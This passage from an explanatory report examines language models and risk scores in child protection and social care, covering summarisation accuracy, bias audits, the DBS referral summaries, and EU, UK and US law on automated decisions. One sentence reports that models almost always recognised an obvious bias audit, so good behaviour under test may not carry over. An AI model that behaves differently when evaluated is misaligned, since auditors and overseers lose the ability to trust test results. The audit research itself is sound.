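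How councils use the saved time will also affect accuracy. One manager in the study wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, but Morgan said his council would not use the savings to give staff more cases. If a council fills the saved hours with extra visits, the first thing social workers lose will be time for careful checking, and the savings measured in the pilot may have depended on that time.

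A simpler way to reduce paperwork is to require less of it. The Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* notes that social workers in England already spend more time than necessary on records because they record too much. A tool that produces long notes without effort could make the files even longer and give the next caseworker more to read.

### British guidance

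On 20 November 2026 the education and health departments published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), guidance for children's and adults' services in England. The government describes it as the first to cover both. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and comes with a short guide for practitioners. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing the use of AI. Her statement addresses one of the main criticisms in the Ada Lovelace study, that councils and policymakers had left individual social workers to manage the risks. But the guidance is non-statutory, so it places no new legal duty on councils, including any that let staff check notes in two minutes.

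In August, the Scottish Government issued its own guidance, *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026), which summarises the laws and principles that already apply. Rules are stricter in health care, where, according to Bruff, the medical devices regulator oversees AI transcription tools. A hospital doctor and a social worker who discuss the same injured child may therefore be using the same kind of software under different rules.

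Social Work England, the profession's regulator, has mostly studied the subject so far. Its *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* found that some employers promote generative AI and give guidance, some allow it without guidance, and some forbid it in work with the public. The Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent* (September 2026) announced the health and social care regulators' plans for shared principles.

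Participants in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* debated whether regulators should set detailed rules. Such rules might prevent errors before they become disciplinary cases, but they might also conflict with the principle that social workers answer for their own practice. That principle works well for a note the social worker wrote herself, but it is harder to apply to a bias that shows up only across hundreds of notes, or to a model whose design she can't inspect.

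The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators and councils to agree on guidance for statutory work and formal proceedings, with clear lines of accountability, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. It also wants the government to make councils list their transcription tools in a public register of algorithms. A parent's lawyer could learn from the register that a council uses such a tool, but not whether the tool drafted a particular paragraph of a court report. If that paragraph is false, Bruff said, it is unclear whether the social worker, the council or the company that built the model should be held responsible.

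## Language models that summarise a file or judge risk

The note of the visit to the boy's home goes into a file that other people will have to read. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, studied 720 families who had worked with a large Canadian agency for up to 840 days. Each family had an average of 73 case notes of about 250 words each, or some 18,000 words in total. A caseworker who takes over such a case may have read little of the file before her first visit.

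A language model can read a case file in moments, but how far anyone can trust its answer depends on the request. If a supervisor asks whether a child's file mentions anyone drinking, she can check a "yes" by finding the sentence. If she asks for a one-page summary, there is no single right answer, because two good caseworkers would write different pages. She can compare each line with the file, but she has to read the whole file to find out what the summary omits. If she asks how much danger the child is in, nothing in the file can confirm the answer, because it depends on what happens later. If the agency closes the case, nobody may ever find out what happened.

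### Finding a fact

Child welfare databases often reduce drugs and alcohol to a single yes or no, while the details are in the caseworkers' written narratives. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could extract these details from caseworkers' narratives of investigation findings in a Midwestern state. The model has 20 billion parameters, few enough to run on the researchers' own machines, so no family's record went to an outside company.

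For each narrative that described a substance problem, the model had to name the kinds of substance involved, out of seven, and copy out the words that supported its answer. A reviewer then read a sample of 100 positive answers for each kind. The model was right every time for alcohol and opioids, 99% of the time for cannabis and stimulants, and 92% for sedatives. The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

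κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which model and reviewer agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was at least 0.94 for those five kinds of substance.

Only 56% of the model's positive answers for hallucinogens were right, and only 35% for inhalants. In one narrative, "acid" meant a solvent for preparing crack cocaine, but the model misclassified it as LSD. In another, it classed tubes for snorting cocaine and heroin as evidence of inhalant abuse. Both substances are also rare in these families, so a few such errors can outnumber the true cases.

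These mistakes are easy to catch because the model quotes its evidence. Of the 1,412 phrases it extracted, 93% appeared word for word in the narrative, so a supervisor could search for most of them and read the surrounding paragraph.

Missed facts are harder to catch. When the model classified about 15,000 records twice, its answer on stimulants changed for 8% of them. If nearly every stimulant it reports is in the file, most of those changes must be cases where one run missed a stimulant that the other found. The reviewer looked for missed problems in 100 records that the model had cleared, but no sample targeted files in which the model found alcohol and missed methamphetamine. An agency could cheaply reduce such misses by running the model several times and keeping everything that any run found.

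Earlier studies that Perron and colleagues review found that models agreed almost perfectly with human reviewers on whether a narrative involved firearms or opioids, and somewhat less on domestic violence, which is more complex to recognise. All this work measures whether the model reads the file correctly, not whether the file is true. A model can correctly identify a neighbour's suspicion of drug use in a file, but the suspicion may still be wrong. The narratives also came from a late stage, after a caseworker had sorted out who did what. A screener has only the caller's account, which may be much less orderly.

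### When a fact needs interpreting

The Canadian researchers asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 of the families showed work on an activity in the family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. One researcher labelled every note by hand for comparison. Agreement between the model and the researcher, measured by kappa, was 0.60 in cases that closed within about five months. It fell to 0.40 in cases lasting eight to thirteen months, where the model reported relevant work in 47% of the notes that contained none. In the longest cases kappa was 0.47.

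Some of the errors came from the set-up. If the plan called for a "safety plan", the model accepted almost any mention of safety as evidence of one. The researchers had removed names to protect the families, so the model often couldn't tell whether the right parent had done what the plan required. It also failed to recognise a hospital's acronym and a psychiatric form as signs that a mother was receiving mental health care. The model was a small version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and a current model with better instructions would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

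A better model would not remove the disagreement among the people who label the notes. Under one plan, the agency was to bring in a family mediator for two separated parents, but the parents quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged their visits herself. Moon and colleagues had to discuss whether this counted as progress on the plan. A manager might not count it, since mediation isn't a caseworker's job, but caseworkers often help in such ways to win a family's trust. Plans also go out of date. Once a parent is under house arrest, caseworkers stop writing notes about visits, and a tool that tracks the old plan will show no progress while the caseworker is busy with something more urgent.

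In this test, the model's answers were less reliable for long and complicated files, which are the ones a supervisor has most reason to want help with.

### The same notes about a man and a woman

Researchers can test a model's summaries without a perfect summary to compare them with, by changing one detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the summary changes. Rickman (2025), of the London School of Economics (LSE), did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He swapped the gender in the records of 617 older people from a London council and had four models summarise both versions. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two from 2019.

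The exercise produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and was more likely to omit or understate women's needs. One pair described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", and a woman with the same notes as "independent" despite her limitations. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* gives that example and reports that Llama 3's language was neutral.

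The difference between the two models is the most useful result for an agency, because it means that bias of this kind is evidently avoidable and that a buyer can test for it before signing a contract. Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, which is a fair point, but a newer version needs its own test. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman said his research had found problems in one model and called for rigorous testing of all of them.

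The study covered older people who needed care and did not examine how the summaries affected decisions. In child protection, if a similarly biased model described a father's drinking as "complex needs" and a mother's as "managing", the mother might miss out on treatment, or the father might face more suspicion. The same method would work on child protection files, with the parents' genders, names or neighbourhood swapped.

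### Summaries for the barring service

Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff in certain roles whom they believe have caused harm or pose a risk of it. Almost 110,000 people are on the barred lists, and they commit an offence if they seek work from which they are barred. Since this autumn or earlier, referrals made through the online portal have reached caseworkers with a summary written by a language model.

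The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* requires central departments, and encourages other public bodies, to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use. The DBS published its record for the summaries in mid-October 2026, and Illingworth (2026) quotes it at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. About 16 triage caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, which is three or four each per working day. They still make every decision and, according to the record, still review the evidence.

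The software first uses one model to caption any images and another to help search the documents for relevant passages. A third model then writes a summary from those passages, with a citation for each point. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages. These checks should catch much of any unsupported content, and a caseworker can click a citation to check the rest.

But the checks compare the summary with the retrieved passages, not with the whole referral. Illingworth points out that if the search misses a page, the summary can leave it out and still pass every check. Suppose a nursery refers a worker for shouting at children, and page 40 of the file mentions a bruise. A summary that leaves out page 40 would contain no false statement, and all its citations would work.

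An omission is also less likely to be discovered than an invented accusation. When the DBS proposes to bar someone, it sends them the information it relies on and allows eight weeks for a reply, so they have both the opportunity and a strong reason to contest anything invented. If a caseworker instead closes the referral because the summary looks harmless, the person referred benefits from the omission and has little reason to point it out.

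The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of at most 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth writes that nobody has published how often the summaries are right. Even if all 140 summaries had been flawless, the tool could still make a serious error in about 2% of referrals (at the 95% confidence level), or about 25 of the 1,200 referrals each month.

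In its own record, the DBS listed over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, compulsory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. Quality checks could do more, but only if the checker reads the whole referral, because a checker who starts from the summary can miss the same page as the first reader.

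### Asking a model what will happen

Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared ChatGPT with 581 English social workers on 12 real, anonymised referrals. In one, which resembles the school nurse's call, a school reported concerns that a girl the researchers call Ava was being neglected. ChatGPT and the social workers read the same text and estimated the probability of later events, such as Ava entering care within six months.

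The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes:

BS = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)²

For question t, f is the probability given to outcome i, and o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. If someone gives Ava a 20% chance of entering care and she stays at home, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If she enters care, the score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and a fifty-fifty guess on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

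ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), but the test treated the scores as if ChatGPT and the social workers had assessed different referrals. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, and if neither were really better, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. ChatGPT's advantage was therefore probably real. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old.

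It is less clear that the model was better at protecting children. Many of the questions were about what the agency would do, such as whether it would hold a strategy meeting or whether the social worker would manage to visit. A forecaster can do well on these by knowing how agencies usually behave. Another limitation is that the model was compared with individuals, whose Brier scores ranged from 0.22, far better than ChatGPT's, to 1.55. Because the Brier score squares the errors, averaging several people's forecasts always gives a score at least as good as their average score. A screening team that pooled its estimates might therefore have matched the model.

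Other tests use people's own assessments as the standard. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, asked 180 adults about a past experience of suicidality, partner violence or substance misuse, and turned the answers into short case descriptions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the type of risk accurately and agreed substantially with participants' own severity ratings, but did less well on suicidality. Every participant had experienced the risk, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms, which make up most of a screener's workload.

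*Can a large language model judge a child's statement?* compares how GPT-4o, a forensic psychologist and a social worker rated the credibility of 65 interviews with child victims of sexual abuse, using the same 19 criteria. Courts and investigators find this judgment difficult. The comparison can show whether the model applies the criteria as professionals do, but not whether the model or the professionals could recognise a false statement, because all the transcripts came from victims.

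Caseworkers' notes might also improve predictions by supplying what points-based forms leave out. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used older statistical methods, not language models, to try to predict which of 277 families in a Midwestern state would not get their children back. The most accurate model based only on standard risk assessments was right 86% of the time overall, but it identified just 17% of the children who did not go home. A model based on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 36%. A coin toss would have identified half of them, but it would also have been wrong about half of the children who did go home. Notes also contain the caseworker's opinions, so if a caseworker has come to doubt a mother, a model may predict the outcome from that doubt without adding any information.

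### Whether the rating depends on who the family is

When a model processes a referral, its input includes the names, the street and the way people talk. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* reports a 2023 finding by Field and colleagues that adding text to administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of which children will be placed outside the home. This is encouraging for models trained on an agency's past cases, but a general-purpose model asked for a rating is a different kind of tool.

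Evidence on general-purpose models comes mostly from other fields, and it conflicts. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites a study in which nine models made recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient identities. The recommendations varied with race, income and housing status in ways that were not medically justified. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. They found no reliable difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons.

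Findings conflict partly because of how researchers question the models. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models share out resources, notes that earlier audits reached contradictory conclusions even about the same models. It also cites evidence that models which express positive attitudes about African Americans can have strongly negative associations with their dialect. A test that swaps names would miss this bias, which could affect how a model assesses a referral that quotes a mother word for word. Vohra and Ravikiran report that the models almost always recognised an obvious audit, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

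They also found that being first on the list helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. An agency that asked a model to rank the morning's referrals could therefore give a family priority because its call came in early and was listed first. Shuffling the list and asking the model again is an easy way to test for this effect and reduce it.

### A paragraph in place of a number

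*Better Together* explains that the Colorado score condensed records workers could already look up. A child with a long history could score high even when the new allegation did not legally amount to abuse or neglect. A language model can read the nurse's account and identify the lit stove, which is an advantage over any of the scores used in Allegheny or Colorado, but a paragraph written by a model is in other respects harder to handle than a numerical score.

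| | Numeric risk score | Language model's summary | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the caller's words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the same answer to the same file | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| What a tester can compare it with | Recorded removals | The whole file | Whatever event the tester chooses |
| Can staff form a view before seeing it? | Yes | Only by reading the file first | Yes |

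The last row matters most for deference. An agency could hold back a model's rating until staff have discussed the referral, as Douglas County did with its score. It can't do that with a summary, which is meant to save staff from reading the file. A supervisor who reads that the boy "sometimes helps with his sister" has already taken in part of the model's judgment through the word "helps".

Some findings about scores probably also apply to text. Requiring staff to justify departing from a model's written recommendation would probably make them defer to it more, as requiring a supervisor's approval to override a score seems to have done in Allegheny.

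Other findings may not transfer to language models. Allegheny's screeners could look past a wrong score because they had the original records, but a caseworker who reads only a summary loses that protection. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded often dismissed a score because the tool lacked context. That objection is much weaker when a model has the contents of the call, so workers might defer to it more, whether or not it interpreted them correctly. The teams also ignored mid-range scores, such as a 12, but a fluent paragraph gives workers no similar sign that the software has little to add.

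Those studies tested numbers, so they can't settle how people respond to prose, but a randomised survey could. *Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) used one with 411 social workers to examine how the framing of a case narrative affects their view of the risk to children. Researchers could use the same design to test summaries written by a language model. They would give every participant the full file and a summary, and some of the summaries would omit one serious fact. Among participants given those summaries, the share who noticed the omission would show how many had read beyond the summary. The DBS could learn something similar from its own caseload by having a second caseworker assess a random sample of referrals without the summary, then comparing the two decisions.

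## When the law requires a person to decide

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) leaves every barring decision to a caseworker. Some agencies must leave decisions to a person because several legal systems limit what software may decide about people. Legislators wrote these limits mostly with lenders, employers and benefits offices in mind. Families get far more protection in court than when a hotline report is screened.

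### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In the leading ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Only the last is much use to a child protection agency, because parents have no contract with the agency and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly consent freely.

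Under the SCHUFA ruling, an agency takes a risk if it relies on a worker clicking "accept" to satisfy Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score could itself be the decision, because lenders drew so strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

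A screening score would fall under this ruling only if staff nearly always followed it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on a German court's description of lending practice, in which too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases. Allegheny's staff closed about a third of the referrals labelled "mandatory", so a European court would find it hard to call that score decisive. It might do so if they had closed only 2%. Many child protection agencies also hold the score and make the decision themselves, so the split between two organisations that worried the judges does not arise. A court could still find that the screener's part was a formality.

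The GDPR's preamble adds that automated decisions of this kind "should not concern a child". Judges use the preamble to interpret the regulation, but it doesn't bind them on its own. A national parliament that wanted software to close low-risk referrals would therefore have to answer this objection, but might still be able to pass such a law. It would also have to give families a way to reach a human, state their view and contest the result, and require the agency to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. If the software used health records, parliament would need to show a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore makes fully automated screening difficult in Europe but doesn't rule it out.

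### Whether the AI Act covers child protection

Article 22 usually doesn't apply when an agency gives a person a real part in the decision. Duties under the EU's AI Act depend instead on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, explain that a company can't take its system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

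The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses is exhaustive, and child protection is not one of its eight areas. Four of the listed uses come close to covering it.

| Listed high-risk use | Why a child protection tool might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public services | A tool that ranks families for childcare affects who gets a service | Nobody applies to be investigated |
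| Assessing who may become a victim of crime | Child abuse is often a crime | The tool must be for the police or another law enforcement body, or for someone acting on its behalf |
| Helping a court to interpret facts or apply the law | A court may commission a report from social services | Tools used by the parties to a case don't count |
| Sorting emergency calls | Some callers report immediate danger | Most referrals don't need a first responder |

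On this reading, a tool that allocates family support is probably high-risk, while a hotline score like Allegheny's is a doubtful case. That would be strange, because a tool used to offer help would face stricter rules than one used to decide whether to send an investigator. Both tools could arguably be included, since the draft treats software that flags a benefits claim for further investigation as high-risk, partly because the flag can delay or end the payments, and a parent under investigation can lose much more than a payment. But the draft gives no child protection example in its discussion of public services, and a court may be reluctant to stretch an exhaustive list.

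If a risk score falls into a listed category, its developer can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks, because that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Text tools can be exempted more easily. For benefits decisions, the draft exempts software that transcribes and summarises a conversation, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary. It also exempts summaries of medical reports if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. Requiring that review is sensible, but it removes much of the time saving that leads an agency to buy such a tool.

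None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The technical standards that developers would use to show compliance are late, and only one had appeared by October, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

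Once the duties apply, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply systems and so neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also suggests that a duty to be aware of something may be hard to enforce. Allegheny's experience supports the first criticism. If screeners there deferred to wrong scores at all, they did so where a county rule had made disagreement harder, and a warning from the developer would not have changed that rule.

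### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the general ban on significant decisions made by software alone has largely gone. An organisation may now make many such decisions this way, provided that it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

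The ban still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, a legal category that includes health and ethnicity. A child protection file nearly always contains some. If the boy's mother takes medication for depression and the software uses that fact, a council can't leave a significant decision about her to the software unless she explicitly consents or the council can show both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. A council might be able to show both, since protecting children is an obvious public interest. The Act also bars fully automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground that includes safeguarding vulnerable people, according to Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. This bar matters more to charities and companies, because councils normally rely on their public duties instead.

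Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A council therefore can't rely on a worker's signature alone. A judge would probably want to know whether the worker had read the file, had time to think and had the authority to disagree. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case, which could make the test stricter or weaker.

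### American courts and the American hotline

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The Constitution and child welfare statutes protect families instead, and those protections get stronger as the state comes closer to permanently taking a child.

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights. It reasoned that the ordinary civil standard splits the risk of a mistake almost equally between parent and state, although wrongly destroying a family is worse than leaving a child in an uncertain position for longer. American law comes closest to reserving a prediction about a child for a person in the Indian Child Welfare Act. For Native American children covered by the Act, ending a parent's rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that staying with the parent is likely to cause serious harm, and the evidence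 must include testimony from a qualified expert witness.

A risk score alone could not meet any of these standards. In Douglas County, a child with the highest score had a 35% chance of removal, and even the ordinary civil standard requires a probability above 50%. The score also predicts what courts will do, so a judge who removed a child because of the score would be reasoning that removal is justified because judges tend to remove such children.

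In an emergency, officials can act before a judge has ruled, but only if they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. A score that estimates risk over the next two years provides little evidence of that.

At the hotline stage, a family has no judge, hearing or standard of proof it could use to resist an investigation. When a caseworker first contacts a parent, she is supposed to explain the allegations under federal law, but she doesn't have to mention an algorithm's score. Several federal appeals courts require consent, a warrant or an emergency before the caseworker can enter the home, but this is little help to a parent who doesn't know they can refuse.

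A child whose referral the agency wrongly closes has even less constitutional protection. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the county had received repeated reports of abuse before a father beat his four-year-old son so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state generally has no constitutional duty to protect a child from a parent's violence. A family harmed by a false negative would therefore have to seek a remedy under state law.

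Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, played down the tool's role by pointing out that court cases have lawyers on both sides, a judge and evidence. Brian Chor, a researcher at Chapin Hall, told the same reporters that the hotline decision matters most because contact with an investigator raises the chance of removal (WHYY carried both comments in 2022). Dalton is right about removal, but most investigated families never see a judge, so the court can't correct a needless investigation.

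General state laws on AI may not fill the gap. Colorado's, as passed in 2024, covered decisions about providing or denying an "essential government service". Under that wording, a parent would face the same difficulty as under the AI Act, because an unwanted investigation is hard to describe as the denial of a service. Legislators then postponed the law and argued over how to rewrite it.

### Three invented cases

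Suppose a screener handles 500 referrals in a year and follows the score every time, but opens the family's file in only nine of them, according to the computer's log. In the EU, a lawyer could argue that the score was the real decision, as in SCHUFA. In the UK, her involvement would probably not count as meaningful. An American parent would have no comparable rule to cite.

The log matters more than the 500 agreements because, if the screener had read every file and still agreed every time, the agency could argue that her own reading of the same history had led her to the model's result. An agency that doesn't record which files its staff opened, or how long they spent on them, may be unable to prove that a person decided anything. If it can't prove this, a European agency needs a law that authorises automated screening, while a British council may be able to continue if it adds the required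 safeguards and satisfies the rules on sensitive data.

A county might investigate every referral that scores 18 or more unless a supervisor agrees to close it, much as Allegheny does. This default is lawful in more places than it may appear, because someone can stop each investigation. If staff do so in a third of cases, European and British judges are unlikely to find that software decided alone.

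The arrangement is weakest when nobody discusses a referral. Suppose that on a busy afternoon the screener doesn't ask for approval to override the default, the supervisor never sees the file, and a caseworker visits the family the next morning. Nobody chose that investigation, although two people could have prevented it. The British test concerns involvement in "the taking of the decision", so an unused power to object may not be enough. The county could largely solve this by requiring the screener to record her reasons whether she accepts the default or departs from it, so that the paperwork doesn't fall only on workers who disagree.

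The agency applies to remove the boy and his sister. A language model drafts the court report from two months of notes, and a worker signs it. Article 22 and its British replacement probably don't apply to the removal, because the judge makes that decision. Under the European Commission's draft, the AI Act's rules for courts might cover the software if the court had commissioned the report and controlled the task, but would not cover it if the agency were only a party presenting its case.

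Older legal duties are more useful here. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, whoever makes the decision, and the Victorian regulator used a similar principle against the department whose worker had used ChatGPT. A parent's lawyer can also ask the worker who signed the report what she saw in a kitchen it describes as filthy, and "the software wrote that sentence" is a damaging answer. But this works only if the lawyer suspects the sentence is wrong. James Arrowsmith of Browne Jacobson recalls that West Midlands Police included an AI hallucination in an intelligence report before a football match, which undermined the whole decision. A false detail about a family's kitchen would attract far less scrutiny.

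### What a family needs to contest a decision

Suppose the boy's mother faces an investigation because her daughter scored 19, and part of that score comes from a jail term served by another woman with the same name. She needs notice, because she can't object to a score she doesn't know exists. She also needs the agency's reasons, or she may spend her one meeting with the caseworker arguing about the nurse's call. She needs the records behind the score to discover the jail term, and the score itself to find out whether the mistake mattered.

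In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation, and that an organisation might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. The mother, for example, could be told that without the jail term her daughter would have scored 16 and the default would not have applied. The right to such an explanation applies only if the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. From the end of 2027, the AI Act should help some people whose cases a human decides. It entitles them to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). But it covers only listed high-risk systems, which may not include a hotline score.

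American agencies differ on whether families can see their scores. WHYY reported in 2022 that Douglas County, Colorado, would give families their scores on request and that Oregon did not share them. Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share them if it adopted the tool it was testing, and a manager there called withholding them unethical. The lawyer Robin Frank recalled that when a judge in Allegheny demanded a family's score, the county resisted because it didn't want the number to influence the case. Allegheny gives its weights to anyone who asks but keeps the family's score from the parent, whereas SCHUFA had told the borrower her score and hidden the weights.

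The county has a point about the judge, who should weigh evidence about these children, not a forecast of what courts usually do. That is a reason to keep the score out of the judge's reasoning, but the mother's lawyer could still see it. Dalton also worries that parents who see their scores may avoid services that could raise those scores. Some might, but secrecy doesn't seem to have reassured Frank's clients. They were already asking whether the county was watching them because they used public programmes, and she couldn't tell them.

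Some limits on disclosure are reasonable. An agency may need to visit before it gives notice, in case a violent parent pressures a child to stay silent. It must also protect the caller's identity. It could meet both needs by disclosing the score and its inputs soon after the first visit, with the caller's details removed.

Even full disclosure would mainly correct scores that are too high, because parents have no motive to complain when their referral is closed because of a score that is too low. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that Britain has had a new statutory system for data protection complaints since June, but someone who knows that something went wrong still has to complain. A two-year-old whose score is too low can't do that, so the agency or an independent auditor has to look for those errors.

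## Which judgments should stay with people, and for what reasons

European and British law sometimes requires a person to take part in a decision, but it doesn't establish which decisions people make better or why a family should care who makes them. There are five main reasons to reserve a judgment for a person. The judgment may need facts that no record contains. It may depend on whether intervening would help, which a risk forecast doesn't measure. It may require weighing one kind of error against another. Someone may have to take responsibility for it and give the family reasons. Or the family may have a right to be heard by a person. Anyone who relies on these reasons has to account for a century of research in which simple formulas usually predicted people's behavior at least as well as experts did.

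### The case for the formula

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began the modern argument, compared two ways of using the same information about a person. An expert can weigh the information in her head, which is clinical prediction, or a formula can be used to weight it according to what happened in past cases, which is statistical prediction.

The earliest study described in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners a point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When Burgess's rule predicted that a man would break parole, it was right 51% of the time. One prison psychiatrist was right 30% of the time when making that prediction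 and another 51%, although both could answer "uncertain" and the rule could not.

Later reviews had similar results. In one, which covered 136 predictions, formulas were clearly more accurate than experts in 46%, clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%, and about as accurate in the rest. In another, which covered 48 predictions, experts were more accurate in 10%.

Recht argues that this result is close to a matter of arithmetic. Take all the families whose records are identical, and let q be the share in which a court later removes a child. Someone gives each of these families the same probability of removal, p. If we measure the error by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome, then:

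average error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nobody can shrink the last term without more information. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, and a formula estimates q by counting past cases. A worker who rates some of these families higher than others on a hunch unrelated to their actual risk increases the average error.

A worker can beat the formula if she knows something it leaves out. Suppose 100 families have the same score, and courts later remove children from ten of them. In ten of the 100 cases the caller mentioned a small child using a stove, and six of those ten end in removal. A worker who uses that detail can forecast 60% for the ten and about 4% for the other 90, which lowers the average error from 0.090, the result of forecasting 10% for every family, to 0.062. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on nine Fridays in ten but has just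 broken his leg. Meehl accepted that experts could spot such exceptions, but he insisted that somebody count how often they were right. If a county's overrides do worse than its scores, workers can't justify them by saying that a case is different.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), answers two common objections to formulas. Dawes cited a study of 29 trained clinicians in response to the claim that better experts would have won. Only five beat a formula that gave every item the same weight, and none beat a formula with fitted weights. The other objection was that formulas predict too weakly to be useful. A university dean objected that a formula's forecasts correlated only 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's, and said, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that 0.4 explains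 16% of the variation and 0.2 explains 4%, and that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest. The same reasoning applies to screening scores. Most children who score 20 stay at home, but that is no reason to prefer a screener who is wrong more often.

Dawes also pointed out that making an exception for one person harms someone else. A university that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had a talent nobody looked for. Similarly, when an agency has a fixed number of caseworkers, each extra visit to one family means one fewer visit to another.

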